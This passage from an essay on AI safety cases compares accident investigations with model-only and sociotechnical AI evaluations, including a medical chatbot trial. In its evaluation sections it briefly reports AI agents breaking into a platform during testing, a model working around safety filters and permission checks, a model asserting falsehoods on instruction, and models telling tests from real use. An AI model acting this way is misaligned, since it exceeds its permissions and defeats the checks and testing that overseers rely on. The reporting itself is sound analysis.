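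According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing considered during development that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't. It rated this hazard only "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and take "immediate action" to correct it. Guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, allowed that assumption. Boeing assumed a response would take about three seconds.

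Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, but it only moved the aircraft's stabiliser, the part of the tail that MCAS controls. It did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the pilots had only one problem to deal with. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also set off a shaking control column and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and the pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first.

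The Lion Air captain reacted to the first MCAS activation in less than two seconds by pulling back on the control column. He did not use the electric trim switches, which could reverse the MCAS input, until the stabiliser had been moving for ten seconds. A different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. They needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand it, then switched off the stabiliser's motor and landed safely. A single figure for response time did not distinguish between noticing a problem, understanding it and choosing the right remedy.

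Telling pilots about the fault was not enough to prevent a second accident. The FAA ordered new instructions for pilots nine days after the Lion Air crash. Four months later, the Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the plane was already so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the column. The data suggest that the switches were no longer in the cutout position shortly before the crash, when MCAS activated again.

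Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, reports that Indonesia's investigators found nine contributing factors in the first crash:

1. Boeing made incorrect assumptions about how pilots would respond.
2. Because of those assumptions and an incomplete review of the warnings, Boeing and the FAA accepted a design that relied on one sensor.
3. MCAS took its reading from a single sensor at a time.
4. Manuals and training left out MCAS.
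5. An alert that the two sensors disagreed did not work on this aircraft.
6. A repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor.
7. Nobody detected the miscalibration when engineers installed it.
8. The previous crew left important details out of the maintenance log.
9. The pilots could not manage the many warnings, the repeated activations and the radio traffic.

The third and fifth factors fall inside a technical boundary. So does the sixth, if the bad sensor counts as a hardware fault rather than a mistake by the repair shop. The other six fall outside.

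The 737 MAX is the strongest evidence of the three against a purely technical boundary, because a mistake about people weakened the technical analysis. Boeing rated the hazard "major", which was correct only if pilots responded as Boeing expected. A "hazardous" or "catastrophic" rating would have required Boeing to analyse more rigorously how individual failures could lead to the hazard, and that analysis might well have exposed the reliance on one sensor.

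### What the counts are worth

| Accident | List of causes | Inside a technical boundary | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nimrod XV230 | Ten main findings of the review | 3 | 7 |
| Tempe | Six causes named by the NTSB | 0 | 6 |
| 737 MAX, Lion Air | Nine contributing factors | 3 | 6 |

Altogether, 19 of the 25 causes fall outside a technical boundary, but this total depends on how the causes are counted. Treating the three failures over the Nimrod's safety case as one cause would lower it. None of the causes the NTSB gave for the Tempe crash fall inside the boundary, but counting its findings instead would put some there. The causes also aren't independent, since the NTSB attributed all three of Uber's failings to the company's inadequate safety culture.

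The number of causes does not measure their importance. In each accident, a better machine would probably have saved lives: a Nimrod without a hot duct near escaping fuel, a car with working emergency brakes, or an airliner whose software compared two sensors. A supporter of a narrow boundary can fairly argue that the organisational causes only explain why nobody fixed the technical ones. This argument is strong for the Nimrod but weaker for the other two, where the designers relied on people as part of the protection without finding out whether those people could provide it.

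### A power cut in San Francisco

In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street and added to the congestion. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. It reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day. But the cars sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and responses to some of them took too long.

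A test of one car at one dark traffic light would probably have gone well. The problem arose because many cars needed the same staff at the same time. The system included Waymo's software, its staffing, and a power company that Waymo did not control.

The invented symptom chatbot could fail in the same way. Suppose ten nurses check the conversations that the software flags as possible emergencies. Each nurse can check six an hour, so together they can check 60. If a flu outbreak raises the number of flagged conversations to 90 an hour, 120 will be waiting after four hours, and someone with a new emergency will have to wait two hours for a nurse. If the safety case assumed that "a nurse reviews every flagged conversation promptly", that assumption would be false during an outbreak, when more people are seriously ill, even though it holds on most days.

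A boundary that begins at deployment can also start too late. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were still under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so the harm arose before any deployment.

### Whether investigators find what they look for

A sceptic could object that these reports reflect the investigators as much as the accidents. An AcciMap has a row for government and a row for regulators, and an analyst who leaves one empty may feel that the work is unfinished. With enough effort, an analyst can usually find a budget cut or a weak rule at those levels, whatever the accident.

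The Nimrod board of inquiry looked for physical causes and found fuel and a hot duct. The later review, instructed to look at the broader issues, found failures of leadership and culture. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) called the loss of the Nimrod "a pure technical failure" and then described the deeper causes as organisational and managerial. Both descriptions are accurate, but someone who read only one of the inquiries would draw the boundary in a different place from someone who read only the other.

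Investigators may also carry a pattern from one accident to the next. The Nimrod review found that the accident's organisational causes resembled those of several other disasters, including the losses of the space shuttles *Challenger* and *Columbia*. In Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, a specialist recalls discussing the parallels with *Columbia* with the reviewer, Haddon-Cave, while the review was still under way. If Haddon-Cave already had *Columbia* in mind, the Nimrod findings do not confirm the *Columbia* findings fully independently. The parallels may still be real, since large organisations under financial pressure have a lot in common.

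The two investigations of the 737 MAX also differed in scope. The NTSB examined how the US had approved the design, and it made recommendations about assumptions, warnings and approval procedures. The Indonesian investigators had to explain the whole accident, so they also examined a repair shop, a maintenance log and the crew's performance. According to World of Aviation, they defined a contributing factor by how its absence would have changed the outcome. This definition is broad, because the absence of almost anything might have changed the outcome. PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds* (2019) quotes an investigator saying that "maybe" the accident would not have happened if any one of the nine factors had been absent.

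The same bias can favour a narrow boundary. Rasmussen notes that accident reviews often blame human error in 70–80% of cases. He argues that this is unsurprising because workers rarely follow instructions exactly, even when nothing goes wrong. An investigator who looks for a broken rule just before an accident will almost always find one. The older reports' preference for individual mistakes makes them at least as unreliable as any preference for organisational causes makes the modern ones.

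### Hindsight and the accidents that did not happen

Hindsight adds to the difficulty. In 1998, a report on the Nimrod warned that a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands threatened safety. The warning looks prophetic now that XV230 has been lost to a fire in flight, but a defence ministry probably receives similar warnings about many ageing machines, most of which don't have such an accident. To judge whether officials should have acted on this warning, an investigator would need to know how it compared with the others they received.

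These reports, like the disasters that Kroll and colleagues collected, leave out organisations that had the same weaknesses but no accident. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, and the company's weak supervision of operators presumably predated that evening.

Probability shows why this matters. Let W be a weakness such as time pressure, and let A be an accident. Reports provide an estimate of P(W | A), the share of accidents in which the weakness was present. An author who is choosing a boundary wants to know how much more likely an accident is with the weakness than without it. Bayes' theorem connects the two:

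P(A | W) / P(A | not W) = [P(W | A) / P(not W | A)] × [P(not W) / P(W)]

Suppose, with invented figures, that investigators found time pressure in 90% of accidents. The first bracket is then 9. If 90% of all organisations work under time pressure, the second bracket is 1/9, the ratio is 1, and time pressure makes no difference. If only 30% work under it, the second bracket is about 2.3, and organisations under time pressure are 21 times as likely as others to have an accident. The accident reports are the same in both cases, so we also need to know how common time pressure is in general, which we can only learn by studying organisations that have not had an accident.

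### What the record still supports

Despite these objections, the 737 MAX shows that a technical boundary is not always enough. One counterexample is sufficient to show this, even if such cases are rare. Boeing analysed the right hazard and tested it in a simulator, but still underrated it because its assumptions about the pilots were wrong.

The evidence about operators is also less prone to bias than the rest because machines recorded it. Video showed where the Uber operator was looking. Flight recorders showed that pilots on three flights with the same kind of fault responded in three different ways, none of them the way Boeing had assumed. An investigator could have reached the same conclusions without knowing Rasmussen's work.

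The argument for including a company's decisions is good where they change an operator's job in a way that someone can check. For example, when Uber removed the second operator, the remaining operator had more to do and nobody else was in the car to notice her using her phone. The evidence is weaker for including broad conditions such as a poor safety culture, which the investigators judged after they knew the outcome. It is weakest for government policy. XV230 would probably have left service before 2006 if its replacement had arrived on time, but knowing this does little to help make the next aircraft safe. The NTSB criticised Arizona for approving tests too casually, but one crash isn't enough evidence to tell whether stricter states were safer.

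An author should therefore use past accidents to choose which assumptions to examine first, not to calculate how wide the boundary should be. For the invented chatbot, the author should examine "a nurse is watching" early because it resembles the assumption that failed in Tempe, and "the user will call an ambulance when the chatbot says so" because it resembles Boeing's assumption about its pilots. The company could check the first against its own staffing records before launch. To check the second, it would have to watch how people respond to that advice, preferably while they are frightened, in pain and distracted.

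## What tests of an AI model alone can support

Model-centric evaluation means testing a model's outputs in isolation and drawing conclusions about safety from them. The tests include benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful replies. A developer can put thousands of questions to a language model overnight and grade the answers, whereas observing how frightened people respond to a chatbot built on that model can take months.

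A good test result supports the claim that the model passed the test. To conclude that the system is safe, an author also needs the usual assumptions about the surrounding software and the users. In addition, the test questions must resemble what users type, and the testers must have looked for the harms that matter.

These premises can matter a lot. Suppose the model in the invented symptom chatbot gives the right advice for 95% of complete descriptions, 60% of users describe their symptoms completely, and 80% follow the advice. If incomplete descriptions always led to the wrong advice, about 46% of users (0.95 × 0.6 × 0.8) would receive the right advice and follow it. Raising the model's score to 99% would increase this only to about 48%. Getting 80% of users to describe their symptoms completely would increase it to about 61%, but testing the model alone gives the company no reason to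 try this.

### The framing trap

Computer scientists had a similar argument about fairness some years earlier. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes a "framing trap", the failure to model the whole system in which a social criterion such as fairness is meant to hold. Its example is a tool that helps judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. The tool gives the judge a score predicting whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. Its developers might guarantee that racial disparity in treatment stays below a certain percentage if courts use the recommended thresholds. But judges make the decisions, and they do not follow such scores consistently.

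Suppose the tool recommends detaining 30% of defendants in each of two groups. A judge follows every recommendation for one group, but in the other also detains one in ten of the people the tool recommends releasing. The detention rates are then 30% and 37%, so the developers' guarantee is false even though they tested the tool correctly.

Selbst and colleagues conclude that fairness is a property of the justice system as a whole, and that the analysis has to include the judge's decisions. A guarantee of fairness is therefore harder to give, because it depends on data about judges that the tool's developers may not have.

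### Safety as a property of the model

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a question about AI safety by looking at a model alone, because the answer depends on the setting in which people use it.

Their best example is phishing, in which an attacker emails someone a link or attachment that does harm when opened. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click, as many honest emails do. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the attacker does not have to show the model. A model could therefore avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails.

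This problem would remain even if developers stopped every jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's refusals), because the attacker is making an ordinary request. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse placed where attackers use the output, as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses already are for phishing. They also expect companies to detect misuse more easily by reviewing an account's whole history than by judging each request as it arrives.

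A company can supply some of the missing context. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes verifying users' credentials, such as institutional affiliation, and answering questions in a risky category like advanced virology only for users whose credentials match. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because the check happens outside the model.

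Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and for copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They also listed intimate images made without consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine who has consented. A developer can still block all nudity, which restricts legitimate users far less than blocking all email would. The case for building a ban into the model therefore depends partly on how much harmless use the ban would prevent.

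The essay is mainly about misuse, although people often quote its title as if it covered every kind of harm. Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument applies less strongly to accidents, and they exclude the problem of people relying too much on flawed medical advice, for which they write that "studying models makes sense". The symptom chatbot belongs in this category, so a critic cannot use the essay to dismiss tests of the chatbot's model. However, Narayanan and Kapoor do not suggest that those tests would be enough.

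### Where to intervene and what to specify

Cullen O'Keefe (2024) agrees with several of these points in his reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, but objects to the blanket claim. He argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model, that other interventions belong in the surrounding system or the setting, and that choosing between them takes skill.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. O'Keefe asks where to fix a problem, while someone writing a safety case must also ask where the evidence will come from. Suppose a company trains its model to ask about a stiff neck whenever someone reports a sudden headache. The change is sensible, but the company can find out whether it helps only by looking at what happens to users.

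Some safety researchers make the more basic objection that nobody has defined what would make a general-purpose model unsafe. Engineers can certify a metal rod because someone has specified the load it must bear, for how long and at what temperatures, so a rod can fail the test. Red teamers look for known faults in a language model, but they usually have no standard for which faults would make it unfit for which uses. On this view, calling such a model safe is meaningless, and anyone who releases it without a standard is releasing an unsafe model.

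A rod is just as strong whether or not anyone has written a standard for it, but without a standard nobody has good grounds for relying on it. A safety case exists to provide those grounds. AI companies have set thresholds for a few catastrophic harms, such as help with biological weapons, so a model can fail tests for those harms. A company whose chatbot answers questions about headaches would have to write its own standard, including how many missed emergencies it would accept.

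### How much context a claim needs

Three kinds of claim about a model differ in how much an author must know about its use.

| Claim | Example for the chatbot's model | Context it needs | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inability:** it cannot do this in any realistic setting | It cannot explain how to make a nerve agent | Little, apart from what counts as realistic | A single success by anyone, with any tools they could realistically have |
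| **Propensity:** it could do this but tends not to | It does not discourage people from seeing a doctor | The instructions it receives, and the length and tone of conversations | Different behaviour under other instructions, or when it does not recognise a test |
| **Accuracy:** it gets this right a certain share of the time | It recognises 95% of emergencies | Who the users are, how they write and how many are seriously ill | A different mix of users or illnesses |

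An inability claim needs little context because it already covers every realistic setting. Some inability claims are easy to establish. For example, a model that can output only the words "ambulance", "clinic" and "home" cannot teach any user to make a poison. It could still answer "home" for a dying person, so the claim rules out only the harm it names.

For a model with open-ended output, the evidence that it cannot do something is usually a series of failed attempts to make it do so. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the success rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. After 3,000 failures, this limit is 0.1%, but at that rate someone who tried 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also search for prompts that the testers did not think of, and the formula does not cover those.

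In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) doubt how strong an inability argument can be when nobody fully understands the model. They note that traditional safety engineers may aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million operations. By the same formula, showing this would take about three million tests without a failure. In some evaluations, jailbreaks have succeeded tens of per cent of the time, though they add that whether this is acceptable depends on the use.

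Testers may also fail to bring out everything a model can do. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), notes that outside groups have reportedly added software to some models and revealed greater hacking abilities than pre-release tests had measured. A claim that a model can't do something can therefore become false after release, without any change to the model, if someone builds better software around it.

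A claim about a model's propensities depends much more on the setting than a claim about its capabilities does. *Position* (2026) draws a similar distinction between alignment, which often depends on context and preferences, and capability control, which aims at limits that hold even when someone tries to break them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model handled harmful requests better when it had the safety instructions that the company uses on its own website. The model was also more willing than other recent Claude models to assert things it knew to be false when its instructions asked for this and it judged the harm to be low.

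Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of the model and found that, in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks to finish a task. Even at a rate of 0.01%, a test of 3,000 prompts would have only about a one in four chance of producing at least one case. A model that can tell a test from real use might produce none, and Bengio and colleagues report that this ability has become more common.

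Accuracy can depend on context even when the model's skill stays the same. Suppose the chatbot recommends an ambulance in 95% of emergencies and in 10% of other cases. If half the cases in a test are emergencies, about 90% of its ambulance recommendations will be right. If only 1% of real conversations involve an emergency, about 9% will be right, and the health service will send about ten unnecessary ambulances for every one needed.

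The test questions may also be easier than real ones. Bengio and colleagues note that leading models can pass medical exams, but also cite a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. A developer who moves a tested model to a new setting faces what Selbst and colleagues call the portability trap. They warn that even two courts may differ too much to share a tool, and the same could be true of two health services.

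### Whether the 2024 examples still hold

Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example still applies to a model that only writes text. An AI agent, which uses software tools to carry out a whole task, may also build the fake web page and collect the stolen passwords. It then handles the malicious part itself and can refuse, and Anthropic now tests whether its models refuse such work. An attacker can still divide the job among several agents so that each handles only a harmless piece.

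The disinformation example is still a good one. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones did, so a model that wrote only true statements could still help a propagandist. When Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an influence campaign, the model scored within the range that the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people.

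The biological example has held up less well over time. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that information on creating pathogens was readily available online, and that the hard parts for a terrorist were obtaining materials, growing cells in a laboratory and spreading the weapon.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, on biology tasks done at a computer. Accuracy was over 17% with the models and about 5% without them, which suggests that the internet alone had not made the relevant information easy to use. However, the models gave no clear benefit on one benchmark of long virology questions.

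*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Only 5.2% of the people with language models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. This seemed to confirm that hands-on work was the real obstacle, but with so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the models. The group with models also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

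Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' conversations and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. In one task, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments before joining them in the laboratory. The original analysis counted 56 people in the group with models as having requested the right fragments. Only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, which suggested that most had failed at the laboratory step.

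But many of the 56 had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right fragments and the right method, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The others might have failed in the laboratory anyway, but bad advice from the models explains at least part of the result. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), by another team from the biosecurity group SecureBio, argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

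By September 2026, Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic had already found this second judgment much less clear for the earlier Mythos 5 than for previous models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

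The claim that a model cannot replace those experts is an inability claim, and others are already challenging it. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for Mythos 5.1, pointed out that the company depends on evaluations that take a lot of human work. The newest automated test it knew of for this threshold was from May. A safety case that relies on the claim should therefore give it an expiry date and explain what would protect the public if the claim proved false.

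Narayanan and Kapoor thus underestimated how much models would come to add, but the way Anthropic now releases its models supports their main conclusion. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The public gets Fable, with filters that block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has some of those filters relaxed and is available only to people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the newer versions. Anthropic clearly doesn't think the two versions are equally safe to give to everyone, as they would be if safety depended only on the weights.

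The two versions also weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be sure of not helping terrorists. A company can refuse such requests from strangers and help vetted laboratories. Vetting has limits, however. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported weapons work, and people like these might well have the credentials to pass vetting.

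A company can use tests of the model to learn when it needs filters and vetting. But the tests are a poor measure of the danger to the public, which also depends on who wants to do harm and what materials they can get. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far such tests are from an estimate of real-world risk. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear whether the tests make the risk look too large or too small.

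### Whether a model can have its own safety case

A company that makes only a model might still want to write a safety case for it, as other industries do for components. McDermid and colleagues distinguish "downstream" safety, which engineers assess for a particular use, from "upstream" safety, which AI companies assess before anyone has chosen a use. Their example of downstream safety is a humanoid robot, which must limit the force it uses near frail people in a care home, whereas the most important protection in a factory may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff approach.

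The car industry has a method that lies between the two. Its standard ISO 26262 allows a supplier to analyse a component without reference to a particular vehicle, as a "safety element out of context". One of the three authors advised on such an analysis for a flat electric motor. A car might have one motor on each wheel, one on the rear axle and one on each front wheel, or just one or two driving the rear wheels.

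These layouts can fail in different ways. A fault in the motor on one wheel could pull the car to one side, while a fault in a single motor on the rear axle could leave the car with no drive at all. The supplier has to analyse every layout a customer might choose, including some that nobody will build. McDermid and colleagues found this more complex than analysing an actual car.

The motor had only a few possible layouts, all in cars. A general-purpose language model might help with homework or triage patients, and its maker could never analyse every use. Apart from a few inability claims, the maker therefore cannot make a safety case that holds whatever the model is used for.

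The model's maker can offer a more modest component case if it states the conditions under which its claims hold. For the symptom chatbot, the maker could report which languages it tested, how accuracy fell when a description left out symptoms, and which version of the model the results cover. The chatbot company would then have to show that its use met those conditions. If the maker had tested only messages from doctors, the company could not rely on the results for a chatbot used by the public.

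The maker can also pass on what it knows about how the model fails. McDermid and colleagues suggest turning these general weaknesses into prompts for a hazard analysis, much as a HAZOP team uses phrases such as "no flow". For example, models may do worse when real inputs differ from their training data. An engineer working on a self-driving car could ask whether moving it from French to German roads would lead it onto an unsafe path, and then check the road signs one by one. McDermid and colleagues call the idea speculative and say it needs more research before it would work for general-purpose AI.

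They also sketch a safety case made of linked modules. One module covers the general-purpose model, including its dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them. Others cover a model adapted for a specific purpose, the wider system around it, and ethical questions such as who bears the risks. For the chatbot, the maker could write the module on the general-purpose model, and the company could write the modules on medical advice and on the system that includes users and nurses.

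Even good component cases can miss a weakness that two components share. Suppose the company adds a second AI system to check the chatbot's replies, and each misses 5% of emergencies. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss 0.25%, or 25 in every 10,000. If they ran on the same model, they might overlook the same unusual descriptions, and both miss nearly 500. McDermid and colleagues warn that even different models may share limitations if trained on the same data. The company would need to test the chatbot and the checker together on difficult cases, and ask each supplier which model its product uses.

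## Testing AI systems with their users and in society

A sociotechnical evaluation tests an AI system together with its users and checks for effects on people who don't use it. These evaluations are much less common than tests of a model alone.

### Three layers of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) sorts evaluations into three layers, each covering more of the setting than the last. Capability evaluations examine the AI system and its parts, such as a model's answers, its training data and the filters around it. Human interaction evaluations examine what happens when people use the system, including whether it works better for some groups than others and whether people come to rely on it too much. Systemic impact evaluations examine effects on society, the economy and the natural environment.

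Misinformation shows how the layers differ. A capability test can show that a model makes false statements. Whether readers believe them depends on who the readers are and whether the product labels its output clearly. Whether the public then loses trust in the news depends on further factors, such as whether a country has respected fact-checkers and news sources.

Weidinger and colleagues assign each layer mainly to whoever can test it best. Model developers should test capabilities because they know their own systems. Companies that build applications should test human interaction because they can observe users. Governments and other outside groups should test systemic impact because they have public data, knowledge of particular sectors and a duty to take a long view. The authors all worked at Google DeepMind, which makes models, and their division leaves the hardest tests to others. But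 their reasons are sound, and they also say that most parties share some responsibility at every layer.

Weidinger and Isaac (2023), in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, report that 85.6% of the existing evaluations their team counted tested capability, 9.1% tested human interaction and 5.3% tested systemic impact.

| Layer | A question it could answer about the invented symptom chatbot | Who should mainly test it | Share of evaluations in 2023 |
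|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Does the model recommend an ambulance when it reads a written case of a bleed on the brain? | The model's maker | 85.6% |
| Human interaction | Does a worried person who uses the chatbot decide to call one? | The company that builds the chatbot | 9.1% |
| Systemic impact | Do ambulances arrive later in regions where many people use the chatbot? | The health service, government or independent researchers | 5.3% |

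These percentages are approximate. They cover only evaluations that the researchers and their reviewers knew of by 10 October 2023 and that someone had already applied to a generative AI system, so they would miss companies' unpublished research on their own users. They also count a benchmark built in a week the same as a two-year field study. Still, the imbalance is so large that a few dozen missing studies would not reverse it. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) later reviewed more than 200 evaluations and also found that most assessed only the model.

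The three layers correspond only loosely to the five candidate boundaries. Capability tests cover the model and the technical system, human interaction tests cover the system in use, and systemic tests cover the affected society. No layer covers the organisations and regulators in between, because Weidinger and colleagues leave company governance to broader safety audits. A company could therefore test its chatbot at all three layers and still not know whether the health service's managers would send the chatbot more callers before seeing data on missed emergencies.

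### Who reports on social impacts

A newer study shows who publishes such evaluations. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts*, collected 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 sources that appeared after release. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 came entirely from developers, and 20 contained developers' results for both their own models and other companies'. The researchers searched between July and October 2025, scored the reports on seven topics using a common scheme, and interviewed developers. The topics were:

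- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- unequal performance for different groups
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

Developers' own reporting was sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined. Third parties covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously, but they cannot find out for themselves where the training data came from or how a company treats its moderators. In the interviews, developers said they gave such disclosures low priority unless the disclosures helped sell the product or a rule required them.

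The study does not show whether the 2023 imbalance has shrunk. Reuel and colleagues left out effects that depend on how people use a model, such as changes in trust or inequality, because the model's developer often lacks the knowledge to assess them. Most of what they counted would therefore belong to the capability layer, even though the study uses the term "social impacts". Their finding about incentives is more useful to a safety case author. A chatbot company that needs information from its model's developer should require it by contract, since the developer is unlikely to volunteer it.

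### The Oxford trial

The invented chatbot's figures come from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a trial that shows how much can go wrong between a model and its users. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action in each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema with friends.

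The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use one of the three language models or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or their own knowledge. Each participant answered one or two scenarios by choosing a course of action and listing the conditions they had in mind. The researchers collected 600 answers from each group.

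The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, 60 times per model and scenario, and searched the participants' conversations for conditions the models had mentioned. Together, these results can show whether a model produced the right answer and whether the user then adopted it.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, working alone, names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
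| The model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had the whole scenario, but only about 69% in conversation. Command R+ did worst with the whole scenario and best in conversation, although the differences between models in conversation were small enough to be due to chance.

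Some of this first loss came from what participants left out. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a bleed on the brain, and the model's advice was to seek emergency care in one case and to lie down in a dark room in the other.

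The second loss, from about 69% to under 34.5%, occurred after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which only 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

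A safety case for the chatbot should pay more attention to the course of action than to the name of the disease, because a person can call an ambulance without knowing what the disease is. The models alone chose the best course of action in only 56.3% of cases, and participants who used them did so in fewer than 44.2%, so most of the shortfall was present before any user was involved. A safety case author who looked only at the 95% result for naming the disease would have been badly misled. Testing the models alone on the course of action would have given enough reason to reject them without a user trial.

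### What the control group shows

The control group did better than the chatbot users at identifying conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant one. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have. The control group was also 1.57 times as likely to name a condition from a list of the more serious ones. The paper's abstract understates the result by describing the chatbot users as "no better than the control group".

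The groups did not differ significantly in the course of action they chose. Overall, 43.0% of answers were correct, compared with 20% expected from random guessing. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent their case was.

This comparison is essential to a claim that a chatbot is *acceptably* safe. A 43% success rate alone would look like proof that chatbots are dangerous, but the comparison with the control group suggests that using these three models made little difference to whether people chose the right level of care. The trial therefore doesn't support a claim that the chatbots improve people's decisions or that they make them worse.

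Rebecca Payne, a doctor and co-author of the study, concluded in the University of Oxford's announcement (2026) that "AI just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician." The trial supports this only for three models from 2024. The participants also acted out scenarios, mostly about common conditions. A person with a real headache might take more care over the answers, or be too frightened to read the reply properly.

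### Why cheaper tests did not predict the result

The researchers checked whether a developer could have foreseen these results without recruiting anyone. They first selected 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The models usually reached the pass mark of about 60%, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a scenario while fewer than 20% of the people who used it got that scenario right.

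The researchers then replaced the participants with another language model, which played the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action either every time or never, whereas real people given the same scenario made different choices.

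A simulation that is too optimistic could still be useful if it showed which scenarios were hardest. If it predicted differences in difficulty perfectly, the regression coefficient would be 1, meaning that a scenario ten percentage points harder for simulated patients was also ten points harder for people. The coefficients were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing a course of action and about zero or slightly negative for naming a condition.

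The researchers simulated patients in only one way, using models that are now old, and someone may build a better simulation. But its developer would have to show that it predicts what people do, which requires at least one trial with people. A chatbot company could sensibly use simulated patients to find obvious faults before such a trial, but not to replace the trial.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

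Language models have become much better since the participants used their chatbots between August and October 2024, but the improvement in their advice about urgency is less clear. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health guidance to the public, in January 2026, and *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test of it on written cases. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), it recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. More caution would reduce the first error but increase the second, so OpenAI would have to improve ChatGPT Health's ability to tell emergencies from milder cases.

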